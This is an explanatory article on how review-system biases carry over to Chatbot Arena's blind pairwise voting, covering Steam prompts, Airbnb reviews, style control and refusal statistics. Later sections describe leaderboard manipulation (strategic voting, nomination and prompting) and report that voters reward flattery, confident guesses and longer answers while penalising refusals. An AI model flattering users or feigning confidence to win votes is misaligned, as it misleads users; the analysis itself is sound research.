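On 30 October 2019, the PC game store Steam began asking players whether they wanted to review a game they had recently played. Reviews rose from about 17,000 a day to about 70,000. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the change to study how prompting affects ratings. The study covered 21.6 million reviews of 315 popular games, posted between 2010 and January 2021. A Steam review either recommends a game or doesn't, and it shows how long the reviewer had played the game at the time of the review.

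Valve, the company that owns Steam, doesn't publish the rule that triggers the prompt, but a jump in reviews at 180 minutes of play reveals it. After the prompt launched, players wrote 2,316 reviews at 179 minutes and 11,163 at 180 minutes. Before the launch, they wrote 3,255 and 3,390.

Chen and colleagues used this threshold in a method called difference in discontinuities. They compared reviews written just before and just after three hours of play, then checked how the difference changed when the prompt launched. If players past three hours had always been a little keener, that difference would also appear before the launch and cancel out. If the pandemic or a seasonal sale affected all players alike, it would change reviews on both sides of the threshold and also cancel out. The method therefore isolates a change that occurs both at three hours of play and at the launch date.

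Within half an hour of the threshold on either side, the ratio of reviews above it to reviews below it rose from 0.97 before the launch to 4.25 after. The jump in the share of positive reviews at the threshold grew by 6.6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues estimate that 96.4% of the added reviews were positive, compared with 85.9% of reviews just below the threshold, probably because players who dislike a game often stop before three hours and never see the prompt.

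This is weaker than random assignment, because people who review at three hours may differ from those who review earlier, and reviews aren't marked to show whether Steam prompted them. But the threshold held up well in checks. In all 40 attempts, the researchers searched a random half of the games for the largest jump and found it at 180 minutes, and the jump also appeared in the other half.

At first, the prompt barely changed the order of games. With 50 reviews per game, the correlation between players' and critics' scores on Metacritic went from 0.42 to 0.41. With 200 reviews per game, it fell by 0.032, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a real decline. Agreement with critics had weakened further by 2021–22, but it is impossible to tell from the study whether the prompt was responsible or the games had changed.

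### What a rating knows and what it shows

Buyers also use ratings to notice when a game has got worse, for example after a bad update. To study this, Chen and colleagues took reviews written in the first two hours of play as a reference and measured pass-through, the share of a month's change in those reviews that also appears in reviews written after more play. Just above the threshold, at three to four hours, pass-through fell from 0.73 before the launch to 0.18 after it. If early reviews became 10 points less positive, reviews at three to four hours fell by about 7 points before the launch and about 2 points after it. Just below the threshold, pass-through fell only from 0.81 to 0.64.

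The study uses signal detection theory to separate two reasons a rating can stop moving. A smoke alarm may miss a fire because its sensor can't tell smoke from cooking fumes, or because its maker set it to ring only for thick smoke. The theory calls the sensor's ability to tell smoke from fumes *sensitivity*, and the amount of smoke needed to set off the alarm the *criterion*. For a rating, sensitivity is the information the reviews contain about a change, and the criterion determines how much of that change the display shows.

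Both can be calculated from the hit rate H, the share of real downturns in which the alarm goes off, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of calm months in which it does:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. A high criterion means the alarm goes off rarely, with few hits and few false alarms.

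Steam's labels, such as "Very Positive", change at fixed percentages, so they are less sensitive to a given shift in opinion when scores are high. If a game has 80% positive reviews, or four positive for each negative, halving that ratio lowers its score to 67%. For a game at 95%, the same halving lowers the score only to 90.5%, a drop about a third as large. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured pass-through in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative reviews, which has no ceiling.

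| | Just below three hours, before and after launch | Just above three hours, before and after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through, percentage points | 0.81, 0.64 | 0.73, 0.18 |
| Pass-through, log odds | 0.89, 0.86 | 0.85, 0.57 |
| Correlation with early reviews, using all reviews | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.36, 0.22 |
| Correlation with early reviews, using 20 reviews per group | 0.28, 0.18 | 0.27, 0.08 |
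| Label falls in a downturn | 47%, 41% | 42%, 12% |
| Label falls in a calm month | 18%, 11% | 14%, 8% |

The ceiling explains about half of the lost pass-through. The rest comes from the added reviews, which respond to a change about half as strongly as voluntary ones. Reviews above the threshold are therefore individually less informative on average, but there are many more of them. When the researchers used them all, the correlation with early reviews fell by only 0.03 more above the threshold than just below it.

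The 95% interval for that last figure runs from −0.13 to 0.06, so the prompt may have lowered the reviews' correlation by up to a third of its original value. It is clearer that the labels were applied less readily after the launch, with the criterion above the threshold rising from 0.64 to 1.25, but this result rests on only 72 downturns before the launch and 32 after. The labels' sensitivity also appeared to fall, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

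Resetting the labels reduces false alarms, but the labels also miss more downturns. On a reconstruction of Steam's public 30-day score, the label fell in 38% of downturns before the launch and 9% after, while false alarms dropped from 10% to 3%. No other rule the researchers tried clearly beat the label at that low rate of false alarms. A rule that gave false alarms in 20% of calm months caught 39% of downturns.

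The early reviews are also an imperfect reference. Chen and colleagues collected 143 episodes in which developers admitted a failure, such as an outage or lost progress, and the score from early reviews didn't fall during them. The score from all reviews fell by 1.0 point in episodes before the launch and by 2.9 in those after it, although only 25 usable episodes came after the launch. Failures mainly produce complaints, and the prompt had added far more praise than complaints, so a surge of complaints could still move the score.

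Herding could also explain the fall in pass-through. Prompted players answer inside the Steam program and needn't see the score on the store page, whereas voluntary reviewers may have read it and followed it. If so, the prompt would have reduced the influence of the displayed score without removing any real information. But holding the previous month's score constant barely changed the result.

### Hiding each side's review from the other

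Before 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as a guest or host submitted it, so the second person to write could return a favour or take revenge. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) analyses an experiment from May and June 2014. For a random group of hosts, Airbnb hid each review until the guest and host had both submitted one, or until two weeks after checkout (Boston University, *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*).

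Reviews were more candid when they were hidden. Holtz and Fradkin report that negative text became 12% more common in guests' reviews and 17% more common in hosts'. One-star ratings from guests fell by 31%, which suggests that many had been retaliatory. People also wrote their reviews sooner, apparently because they were curious about what the other side had said.

These changes were small in absolute terms. The share of five-star ratings from guests fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of guests' reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. Guests' average rating fell by 0.25%, around a hundredth of a star. Retaliation did occur, but removing the opportunity for it left nearly all of the high ratings in place. Fradkin and colleagues also report that the more honest reviews did not help guests avoid bad listings.

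### Replacing numbers with words

If fear of revenge explains so little, raters may give five stars because five has come to mean "fine". Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested this in the freelance marketplace where Filippas and colleagues had measured rating inflation. For 90 days in summer 2018, the site added an optional private question to its feedback form and randomly assigned each client one of six versions.

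Two versions used the same words to ask how the client would rate the freelancer overall, but one offered the numbers 0 to 5 and the other offered "Terrible", "Mediocre", "Good", "Great", "Phenomenal" and "Best possible freelancer!" Other versions asked how the freelancer compared with the client's expectations or with freelancers the client had hired before. All the verbal scales had more positive options than negative ones, so that a client could be kind without choosing the top option.

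On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were fives, while the top option on the verbal scales never received more than 35.8%. Adding a promise that the answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score, as one version did, made almost no difference. Clients seem to have chosen the top verbal option less often because calling an ordinary freelancer the best they had ever hired would have felt like a lie, while giving the same person five out of five did not.

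A wider spread of ratings is useful only if it reflects real differences, so Garg and Johari checked whether clients hired the same freelancer again. Clients who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" rehired at 1.56 times the average rate, and those who gave a numeric five at 1.18 times. Some of that gap is expected, since a mark that few people receive picks out a more select group. But rehire rates also differed between the middle marks on the verbal scale, whereas clients who gave anything below a numeric five almost never rehired.

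The verbal ratings didn't drift upward during the 90 days, whereas the average star rating rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in the three months after the same site introduced stars in 2007. But clients who rated often became more generous, by roughly one point per 100 ratings. The verbal ratings were also private. Filippas and colleagues had found that private scores on this site began to rise once they appeared on profiles, so the verbal ratings might rise too if freelancers' incomes came to depend on them.

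### Applying a result to another site

Random assignment provides good evidence that an up-vote raised ratings on one news site, but the effect may differ in size or even direction elsewhere. Asking for more reviews raised scores on Steam, left the average about the same on the European travel site and lowered ratings on Airbnb. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which hotels that joined TripAdvisor's solicitation programme gained 0.151 stars.

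These results are compatible because a request changes a rating by adding people who would otherwise have stayed silent, and those people differ from site to site. Steam prompted players who had played a game for three hours, while Airbnb offered a coupon to guests who had not written a review after several days. To predict the effect on a new site, a researcher has to know who stays silent there and whom the request will reach.

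The same reasoning applies to the quiet labels, which Chen and colleagues expect wherever a product can change after sale, a prompt for feedback reaches mainly people who kept using the product, and the site compares its score with fixed thresholds. They name feedback buttons on AI assistants as a possible case but have no data from any. Arena ranks models against each other and has no such fixed labels, though it changed whom it asks for votes when it began turning ordinary chats into battles. Steam's experience is a good reason to compare those votes with votes from people who came to judge models, but it gives no basis for guessing which way they will differ.

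## Which distortions should survive blind pairwise voting: the mathematics

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two models' scores. A distortion that affects both answers in a battle equally therefore has no effect on the ranking, but one that favours some models over others does. This difference can be used to predict which problems of star ratings Arena should share, but measuring the size of each problem requires data.

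### Generosity cancels, a taste for formatting does not

Suppose two voters privately mark answers out of ten. The strict voter gives model A's answer 5 and model B's 4, and the generous voter gives them 9 and 8. Both vote for A. On a review site, the generous person might rate only B and the strict one only A, so B would lead by 8 to 5 although both people prefer A. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the voting site of that name, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask only which answer is better because it is hard to make a large crowd apply one grading standard.

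In the formula, a generous voter adds the same amount g to the appeal of both answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^([(s_B + g) − (s_A + g)] / 400))

The two g's cancel, even if g grows every year, as it seems to have done among employers on the freelance site. More generous voters therefore can't explain why Arena's top score rose from 1507 in early September 2026 to 1527 in late November. Courtesy should matter little too, because a vote that spares one developer denies another a win.

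A voter preference can distort the ranking when it favors something that only some models do. Suppose voters like headings and bullet points enough that using them is worth 50 rating points. The bonus cancels when both models use them, but a model that uses them wins 57% of its battles against an equally good model that writes in plain paragraphs. Collecting more votes would measure the bonus more precisely but not remove it.

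Style control tries to remove such bonuses by adding a term to the difference in scores:

s_A − s_B + β(x_A − x_B)

Here x is a measurable feature such as length, and β is its estimated effect on votes. The adjustment works only for features that someone has thought to measure. Also, if longer answers tend to contain more correct detail, β will include some of the value of that detail, and the adjustment will remove credit that models deserve for providing it.

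Careless voters mainly change the size of the gaps between models' ratings. If a fifth of voters click at random, a model that should win 70% of its battles wins 66%, so it stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 147 points to 115.

Users who don't vote can have the opposite effect. Suppose 50% of users prefer A, 30% prefer B and 20% can't decide. A leads by 70 rating points if the undecided users vote for a tie, and by 89 if they leave without voting. On review sites, averages are higher partly because people with moderate opinions often don't post. Here, the missing votes only exaggerate a lead that A already has. They could change the order of models if some models lost more votes than others, for example if users who received a refusal closed the page instead of voting against it.

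### The choice of prompts

Arena chooses the models for each battle, so voters can't pick the ones they expect to like. That removes acquisition bias, which raises star ratings because people mostly buy what they think will suit them. But voters still choose the prompts. If a difficult prompt makes both answers equally worse, the effect cancels out, but a coding prompt favours whichever model is better at coding.

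Take a model that wins 70% of its coding battles against a rival and 40% of the rest. If c is the share of prompts that involve coding, its overall win rate is

c × 70% + (1 − c) × 40%

When coding makes up 60% of prompts, the model wins 58% of all battles and leads by 56 points. When coding makes up 20%, it wins 46% and trails by 28 points. The two models are level when a third of the prompts involve coding. The gap between them shifts by 84 points, more than three times the difference between first and tenth place in November's ranking, even though neither model has changed and every vote is honest.

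Arena reweights votes to correct for how often each model appears, but this leaves the mix of prompts unchanged. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that when voters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the calculation estimates the best-fitting scores for a fixed population of prompts, with equal weight on every pair of models. The correct scores change if the population of prompts changes. In the example, a lawyer who never writes code should choose the rival, which wins 60% of the battles that don't involve coding, even when a coding-heavy mix of prompts puts it 56 points behind.

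Arena's prompts don't represent the world's population evenly. Of the conversations Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used about 89,000 Arena votes to rank models separately by language, and found large differences between the rankings. xAI's Grok-4 was in the top five of 52 models overall but came last for the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of the differences must be luck, since some groups had as few as 50 votes, far too few to rank 52 models.

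The mix changed in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from converted chats, which involve more coding. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes from these chats. Models that are relatively strong at coding should have gained from the change without improving.

### Why herding needs visible choices

People can copy one another even when everyone is sensible and nobody feels pressure to conform. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a model in which people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint, which is right with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their hints.

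Ann goes first, has a favourable hint and adopts. Bob can infer her hint from her choice. If his own hint is favourable he adopts as well, and if it is unfavourable the two hints cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose Bob adopts. Carol now knows that Ann's hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was, so she should adopt even if her own hint is unfavourable. This means nobody can infer her hint from her choice, so everyone after her is in the same position and adopts too.

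This is an information cascade, in which the best choice for each person no longer depends on what that person privately knows. The chance that the crowd settles on the correct choice is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

If each hint is right 60% of the time, the crowd is right 63% of the time, hardly better than Ann alone. If 101 people with equally reliable hints voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

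Carol can follow Ann and Bob only because she sees what they chose. An Arena voter can look up the whole ranking but doesn't know which two models produced the answers being compared. A cascade therefore can't start within a battle, and nothing on Arena corresponds to the random first up-vote that raised later ratings in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues.

Visible reviews also affect who tries a product. Baek, Dinev and Lykouris (2024), in *Social Learning with Limited Attention*, studied shops that show the newest review first. A bad review puts off buyers, so it stays on top longer before someone buys the product and posts a newer one. Suppose customers read only the newest review, and 80% buy after a good one but only 20% after a bad one. A good review then stays on top for 1.25 customers on average and a bad one for five. Even if half of all reviews are good, customers see a bad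 one 80% of the time. On Arena, the site chooses which models compete, so one user's bad experience doesn't keep a model out of the next user's battle.

Reputation can still affect votes if voters recognise a model's style. Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that mentioned the names of models or companies, but this doesn't hide a familiar way of writing. Suppose a tenth of voters recognise a famous model and choose it 80% of the time over an equally good rival, while the rest split evenly. The famous model wins 53% of the battles and leads by 21 points, nearly the gap between first and tenth place in November. A high rank could make the model more famous and its style easier to recognise, so this kind of herding could reinforce itself. Recognition could also hurt a model whose developer voters dislike.

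### How votes on other models move a ranking

Fake votes should be harder to use on Arena than fake reviews are on a shop's website. Someone who wants to praise a kettle can go straight to its page, but an Arena voter has to wait for the right model to appear. If Arena drew evenly from all 427 models in its text ranking, a particular model would appear in about one battle in 214. The wait for a current model is shorter because Arena has retired many of the 427. However, a weakness in the ranking also lets a manipulator use some of the battles in which the model doesn't appear.

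Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley-Terry calculation puts models in the same order as the Borda count, an election rule. In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins. Dividing a candidate's points by its number of comparisons with rivals gives its average chance of beating a rival.

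The two methods agree because the Bradley-Terry calculation picks scores that make each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If every pair has equal weight, the predicted wins of model i are the sum, over all its rivals j, of

1 / (1 + 10^((s_j − s_i) / 400))

This total is always larger for a model with a higher score, so the model with more actual wins must have the higher score.

The proof assumes that votes are unlimited and that every pair of models is equally likely to be drawn. Arena draws some pairs more often than others, but Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's probability of being drawn, to estimate what equal sampling would give. The result should therefore hold approximately for Arena.

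Suppose 100 voters have these preferences among models A, B and C:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | B | A | C |
| 25 | A | B | C |
| 15 | A | C | B |

B comes first with 145 points, ahead of A with 140 and C with 15. B also beats A by 60 votes to 40 when only those two compete.

A's supporters can put A in first place by changing only their votes between B and C. B beats C by 85 to 15. If six people who prefer B to C vote for C instead, B drops to 139 points and A takes first place with an unchanged 140. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward this kind of misreporting. To do it on Arena, a voter would have to recognise B and C from their anonymous answers.

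A new entry can have the same effect even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose someone adds a copy of C, and all 100 voters regard it as equal to the original. A beats both C and its copy every time, so its average win rate is (40 + 100 + 100) / 3, or 80%. B's is (60 + 85 + 85) / 3, about 77%. A is now first, although B still beats every other model in direct comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this is a known failing of the Borda count. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) that removing a model can also change the order of the others. Arena regularly retires old models.

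The extra copy matters because these preferences don't fit on a single scale. B beats A, but A does better than B against C. If the Bradley-Terry model described voters perfectly, adding or removing C would not change the order of A and B once there were enough honest votes. False votes would still distort the ranking, and so would choosing the best of several variants. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) found in simulations that a developer with several near-identical entries can benefit from whichever one scores highest by chance.

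Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, call the two tactics strategic voting and strategic nomination, and add a third, strategic prompting. In their simulations on Arena data, each tactic could lift some models by 15 places or more.

Strategic prompting works by changing the mix of prompts, so the voter doesn't need to know which model is which. Suppose the model that wins 70% of coding battles and 40% of the rest has fought 1,000 battles against its rival, 200 of them about coding, and has won 46% overall. If its supporters add 200 more coding battles and honestly vote for the better answer each time, it should have 600 wins in 1,200 battles, a tie. A filter for dishonest votes would find none. The site would still have to pair these two models, but a model that is good at coding compared with most of its rivals gains from coding prompts in nearly all of its battles.

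### Why rare failures barely change a score

Safety often depends on things that seldom happen. Imagine two models that give equally good answers, except that one gives a dangerous answer once in 500 battles and the other once in 5,000. Assume that voters always notice a dangerous answer and vote against it, and that each model wins half of its other battles. If f is the failure rate, the win rate is

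½ × (1 − f)

The model that fails more often wins 49.90% of its battles, and the other wins 49.99%. When the failure rate f is small, a model loses about 347 × f points, which is 0.69 points for the first model and 0.07 for the second. A tenfold difference in danger therefore produces a gap of about 0.6 points.

In early September 2026, IT之家 listed the leader of the text ranking with 27,189 votes and a margin of error of 5 points either way. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so reducing it to 0.6 points would take about 1.9 million votes for that one model. Yet in 27,189 battles, the worse model would give about 54 dangerous answers on average, and the better one about five. Someone reading the conversations who could recognise a dangerous answer would easily see the difference, but the score mixes those few answers with thousands of ordinary ones.

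The assumption about voters is also generous. If they notice only half of the dangerous answers and otherwise vote as usual, the difference falls to 0.3 points. If the users who receive dangerous answers asked for them, they may vote for those answers, and the more dangerous model would gain.

Star averages also barely reflect rare but serious failures. If one kettle in 500 catches fire and its owner gives it one star, an average of 4.5 falls only to 4.493. But a shopper can read the review about the fire, whereas an Arena score comes with no such warning.

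A vote also can't record how bad an answer was. A model loses one battle whether its answer was slightly dull or could poison somebody. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count gives extreme benefits and harms too little weight compared with averaging the benefits themselves. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to each of the 20% of users who need it and annoys the other 80%, which counts as minus one unit each. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes.

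In the same paper, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when people judge answers by different standards. They trained programs to predict which of two AI answers people would prefer, then ran them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A program trained on judgments of helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts. One trained on judgments of harmlessness did so for 4%, and one trained on both kinds for 25%. These programs are used to train chatbots, not to rank them, so the percentages don't apply to Arena. But Arena doesn't give its voters a grading standard, so its scores probably combine helpfulness and safety in unknown proportions.

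### Predictions for Arena

The table sets out what to expect if Arena's voters see only the two answers and the site draws the models as it describes.

| Distortion | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General generosity and rating inflation | Cancels | The same voter judges both answers |
| Choosing products one expects to like | Cancels | Arena draws the models |
| Silence from people with moderate opinions | Weakened | It stretches the gaps but changes the order only if silence depends on the model |
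| Herding | Weakened | Voters can't link the answers to the ranking unless they recognise a style |
| Fake votes for a chosen model | Weakened | The voter has to wait for the model and recognise it |
| Taste for length, formatting or tone | Carries over | Only some models benefit |
| Unrepresentative users and tasks | Carries over | Models have different strengths, and users choose the prompts |
| Rare but serious failures | Carries over | Ordinary answers outnumber them, and each costs only one vote |
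| False votes on a model's rivals | New | The ranking follows the Borda count |
| Adding or removing other models | New | Average win rates depend on which rivals take part |
| Honest votes on prompts chosen to favour a model | New | Extra prompts of one kind change the mix |

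## What Arena's vote records show

Arena has released several batches of votes together with the conversations, so researchers can check for the biases that should survive blind voting. Arena draws the models for each battle at random, as in an experiment, so when one model keeps beating another, something in its answers is the cause. It is much harder to tell which feature of the answers is responsible, because length, tone and refusals are not assigned at random, and their effects are mixed up with those of everything else about the model.

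### Who votes, and how often

By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user. The site was receiving one or two thousand votes a day, with spikes when it added models or updated the ranking. Those spikes suggest that many voters follow AI news.

Arena describes its voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't say how many there are of each. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* presents a release of about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, and the fields it lists describe the conversation and the vote but not the voter. The number of voters is also unknown. Caoui (2025) points out in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* that the 2025 records identify people only within a session, so someone who comes back the next day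 looks like a new user. An earlier release, from June to August 2024, tracks users and shows that 49,382 people cast 106,134 votes.

A little more is known about people who vote on models that search the web. *Search Arena* (2025) reports 11,650 users in 136 countries, writing in 71 languages. The number of countries doesn't show whether most votes come from two or three of them.

Voters' ages, jobs and education are unknown, as are their reasons for voting. Caoui expects researchers, engineers and early adopters to be over-represented, and warns that they may notice small differences in quality or formatting that other people would miss. Their votes would then make preferences look stronger than they are in the general public. Settling this would require comparing Arena's voters with a panel recruited to be representative.

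Most battles also seem to end without a vote. LMArena announced its first 3 million votes in April 2025 and says it had served "tens of millions" of battle pairings by then. Even if that means only 20 million, only about 15% ended in a vote. The platform's totals for late 2026 give a similar figure, 12%, although they include ordinary chats. On eBay, where 68% of buyers left a rating, a good deal of mild dissatisfaction still went unreported. Arena's 2025 release contains only battles that ended in a vote, so researchers can't use it to find out what non-voters saw before they left.

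### What people ask

The share of Arena prompts that concern programming depends heavily on the definition, and estimates range from 13% to 30% even for the same 2025 release. Caoui assigns every English conversation a single topic and counts 13% as coding. LMArena uses tags that can overlap, and tagged 26% of recent prompts as coding. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes into topics and put about 30% under software development and AI. In October 2025, Arena narrowed its coding category after finding that it included prompts that only looked like code.

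By any of these counts, technical questions are more common on Arena than in everyday chatbot use. Caoui compared Arena's topics with published figures for ChatGPT and found that seeking information, writing and practical guidance are the three largest on both. But coding and mathematics made up 17% of English battles in Arena's 2025 release, against about 5% of ChatGPT conversations that year. Arena's mix also changes over time, with English falling from 77% of conversations in the early data to slightly more than half by mid-2025.

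Jung and colleagues also grouped the prompts by topic, first into 400 narrow clusters and then into 53 broader categories, and found that the ranking of models varied from one category to another. Some variation is inevitable because each category has only a fraction of the votes. To check that the variation didn't come from how they had drawn the categories, they repeated the grouping with different numbers of clusters. The runs agreed 86% of the time on whether a prompt belonged to the categories whose rankings differed most from the overall ranking or to those whose rankings were closest to it. Jung and colleagues conclude that a leaderboard should let readers choose their own weights, and they built a tool that does so.

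Caoui's analysis gives some idea of why the rankings differ. It estimates how each characteristic of an answer affects its chance of winning, and how that effect varies with the prompt. Complex language helps an answer to a mathematics or coding question but usually hurts one that gives practical advice. Models with high scores on coding tests do better on technical prompts. On writing, casual conversation and requests for information, they tend to get fewer votes, after controlling for their other characteristics. Caoui suggests that developers may have improved coding ability in ways that made models less fluent on other tasks, though the votes alone aren't enough to confirm this.

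Some prompts hardly test the models. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 that contained only a greeting, such as "hi there". The answers were often nearly identical, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across the whole release. Jung and colleagues read this as arbitrary clicking, which would only shrink the gaps between models. But voters may also have preferred the friendlier greeting, which would favour models with a warm style. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a question that users like to try on new models.

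Arena filters out some of these votes. Since July 2025, it has kept only a limited number of votes on the most frequent prompts, which discards around 10% of all votes. This filter counts identical prompts, so it may miss a popular question that people word slightly differently. Arena also drops conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's name, which make up fewer than 4% of the total. In September 2025, it added a filter for people whose voting pattern suggests that they choose arbitrarily.

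### Several votes in one conversation

Since May 2025, Arena users have been able to continue a conversation after voting. The next two models both receive the winning answer as part of the conversation. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's data were the second or later in a session, and the longest session had 118 votes. One user can therefore cast many votes about the same subject.

In these later votes, every Google Gemini model did worse than in first votes, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. When LMArena looked only at battles that followed a win by another Gemini model, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell much less. LMArena inferred that Gemini models work better when the earlier text comes from a Gemini model.

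Self-selection could also produce this result. A user who has just voted for a Gemini answer is more likely than average to like Gemini's writing, or to have a problem that Gemini handles well. Restricting the comparison to those users would raise Gemini's win rate even if the earlier text had no effect. To separate the two explanations, Arena would have to choose at random which of the two earlier answers it passes on.

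### How style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, published a method for separating an answer's content from its presentation. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) introduces the method with two questions from users, who asked why OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked so low.

Their method, style control, adds four features of each pair of answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation. They are length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For length, the feature is

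z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. A 20-token difference gives a z of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20.

The calculation estimates a separate effect on votes for each of the four features, together with the models' scores. Suppose length were worth 60 × z points. A model whose answers were always twice as long as its rival's would get 20 points of its lead from length, and the adjustment would remove those points from its score. The adjusted ranking estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

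The method can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because each model's answers vary in length. If GPT-4o-mini wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the method attributes the extra wins to length.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect, and the three kinds of formatting had only small effects.

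LMSYS first published the style-controlled ranking as an alternative to the ordinary one, and it became the default within a year. On 26 August 2025, Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to the ranking without style control, because style seemed to affect search votes differently. The announcement implies that style control was by then the default elsewhere.

### Do voters really prefer longer answers?

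Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and acknowledge that length can correlate with quality, for instance when a model explains its reasoning step by step.

The preference for longer answers appears in more than one analysis. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) examined nearly 50,000 Arena battles and found that, holding constant which models were competing, an answer one standard deviation longer than average won 7.9 percentage points more often. LMArena also found that the effects of style stayed fairly stable during 2025.

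*Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) reports the opposite: shorter answers won 57.9% of the time. This is a simple count that doesn't adjust for which models wrote the answers, so it is weaker evidence than the two regressions. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found strong preferences in Arena data for both thoroughness and conciseness, along with clarity and accuracy, so people don't want length for its own sake. In computing topics, "concise" often meant compact code. A voter might well prefer a long explanation of a tax rule but a short answer to a yes-or-no question.

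### Tone, flattery and citations

In April 2025, Arena added emojis and emotional tone to the four features from 2024, using a Google model to sort answers into five classes of tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of 100 rating points, far more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. Tone probably doesn't account for all of it, since newer and better models may also give more cheerful answers.

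Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena adjusted the ranking for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

Caoui reached a similar result with a different method. Voters preferred positive answers to neutral ones. Positive answers included those that complimented the user, for example on asking an insightful question. Voters strongly disliked negative answers and tentative ones, which used phrases such as "this might help" or "I don't know".

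Voters' dislike of tentative answers is a problem for anyone who reads an Arena score as a sign of reliability. A warning that a drug dose is uncertain is useful to the user, but an answer that includes one may lose to a confident guess. Caoui's analysis doesn't establish how often this happens. Its tone label groups tentative answers that are honest about a hard question with those that are merely vague.

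Answers on Arena have moved in the direction that voters reward. Between the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025, the average answer doubled in length and went from 6 bold passages to 18. The share of answers with a positive tone grew from 12% to 18%, and assertive answers became more common and tentative ones rarer. Developers may have trained their models to please voters like Arena's, but the trends don't prove it, because developers had other reasons to make these changes, including their own customers' tastes.

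Citations can mislead voters in a similar way. In *Search Arena*, users favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims attached to them. Voters can count citations at a glance, but checking one means opening the page and reading it, so an answer can win votes by looking reliable.

### What a refusal costs

An ethical refusal is an answer that declines a request on grounds of harm or policy, not because the model is unable to do it. To find out how voters treat such answers, Pasch labelled 3,500 Arena answers by hand and trained a language model to sort the rest. The trained model's labels matched the hand labels for 88% of the answers not used in its training. Pasch then applied it to 49,938 battles in which the user had sent a single prompt. Some answers only carried a disclaimer, where the model mentioned a concern or limitation but still attempted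 the task.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Disclaimer on ethical grounds | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Disclaimer on technical grounds | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

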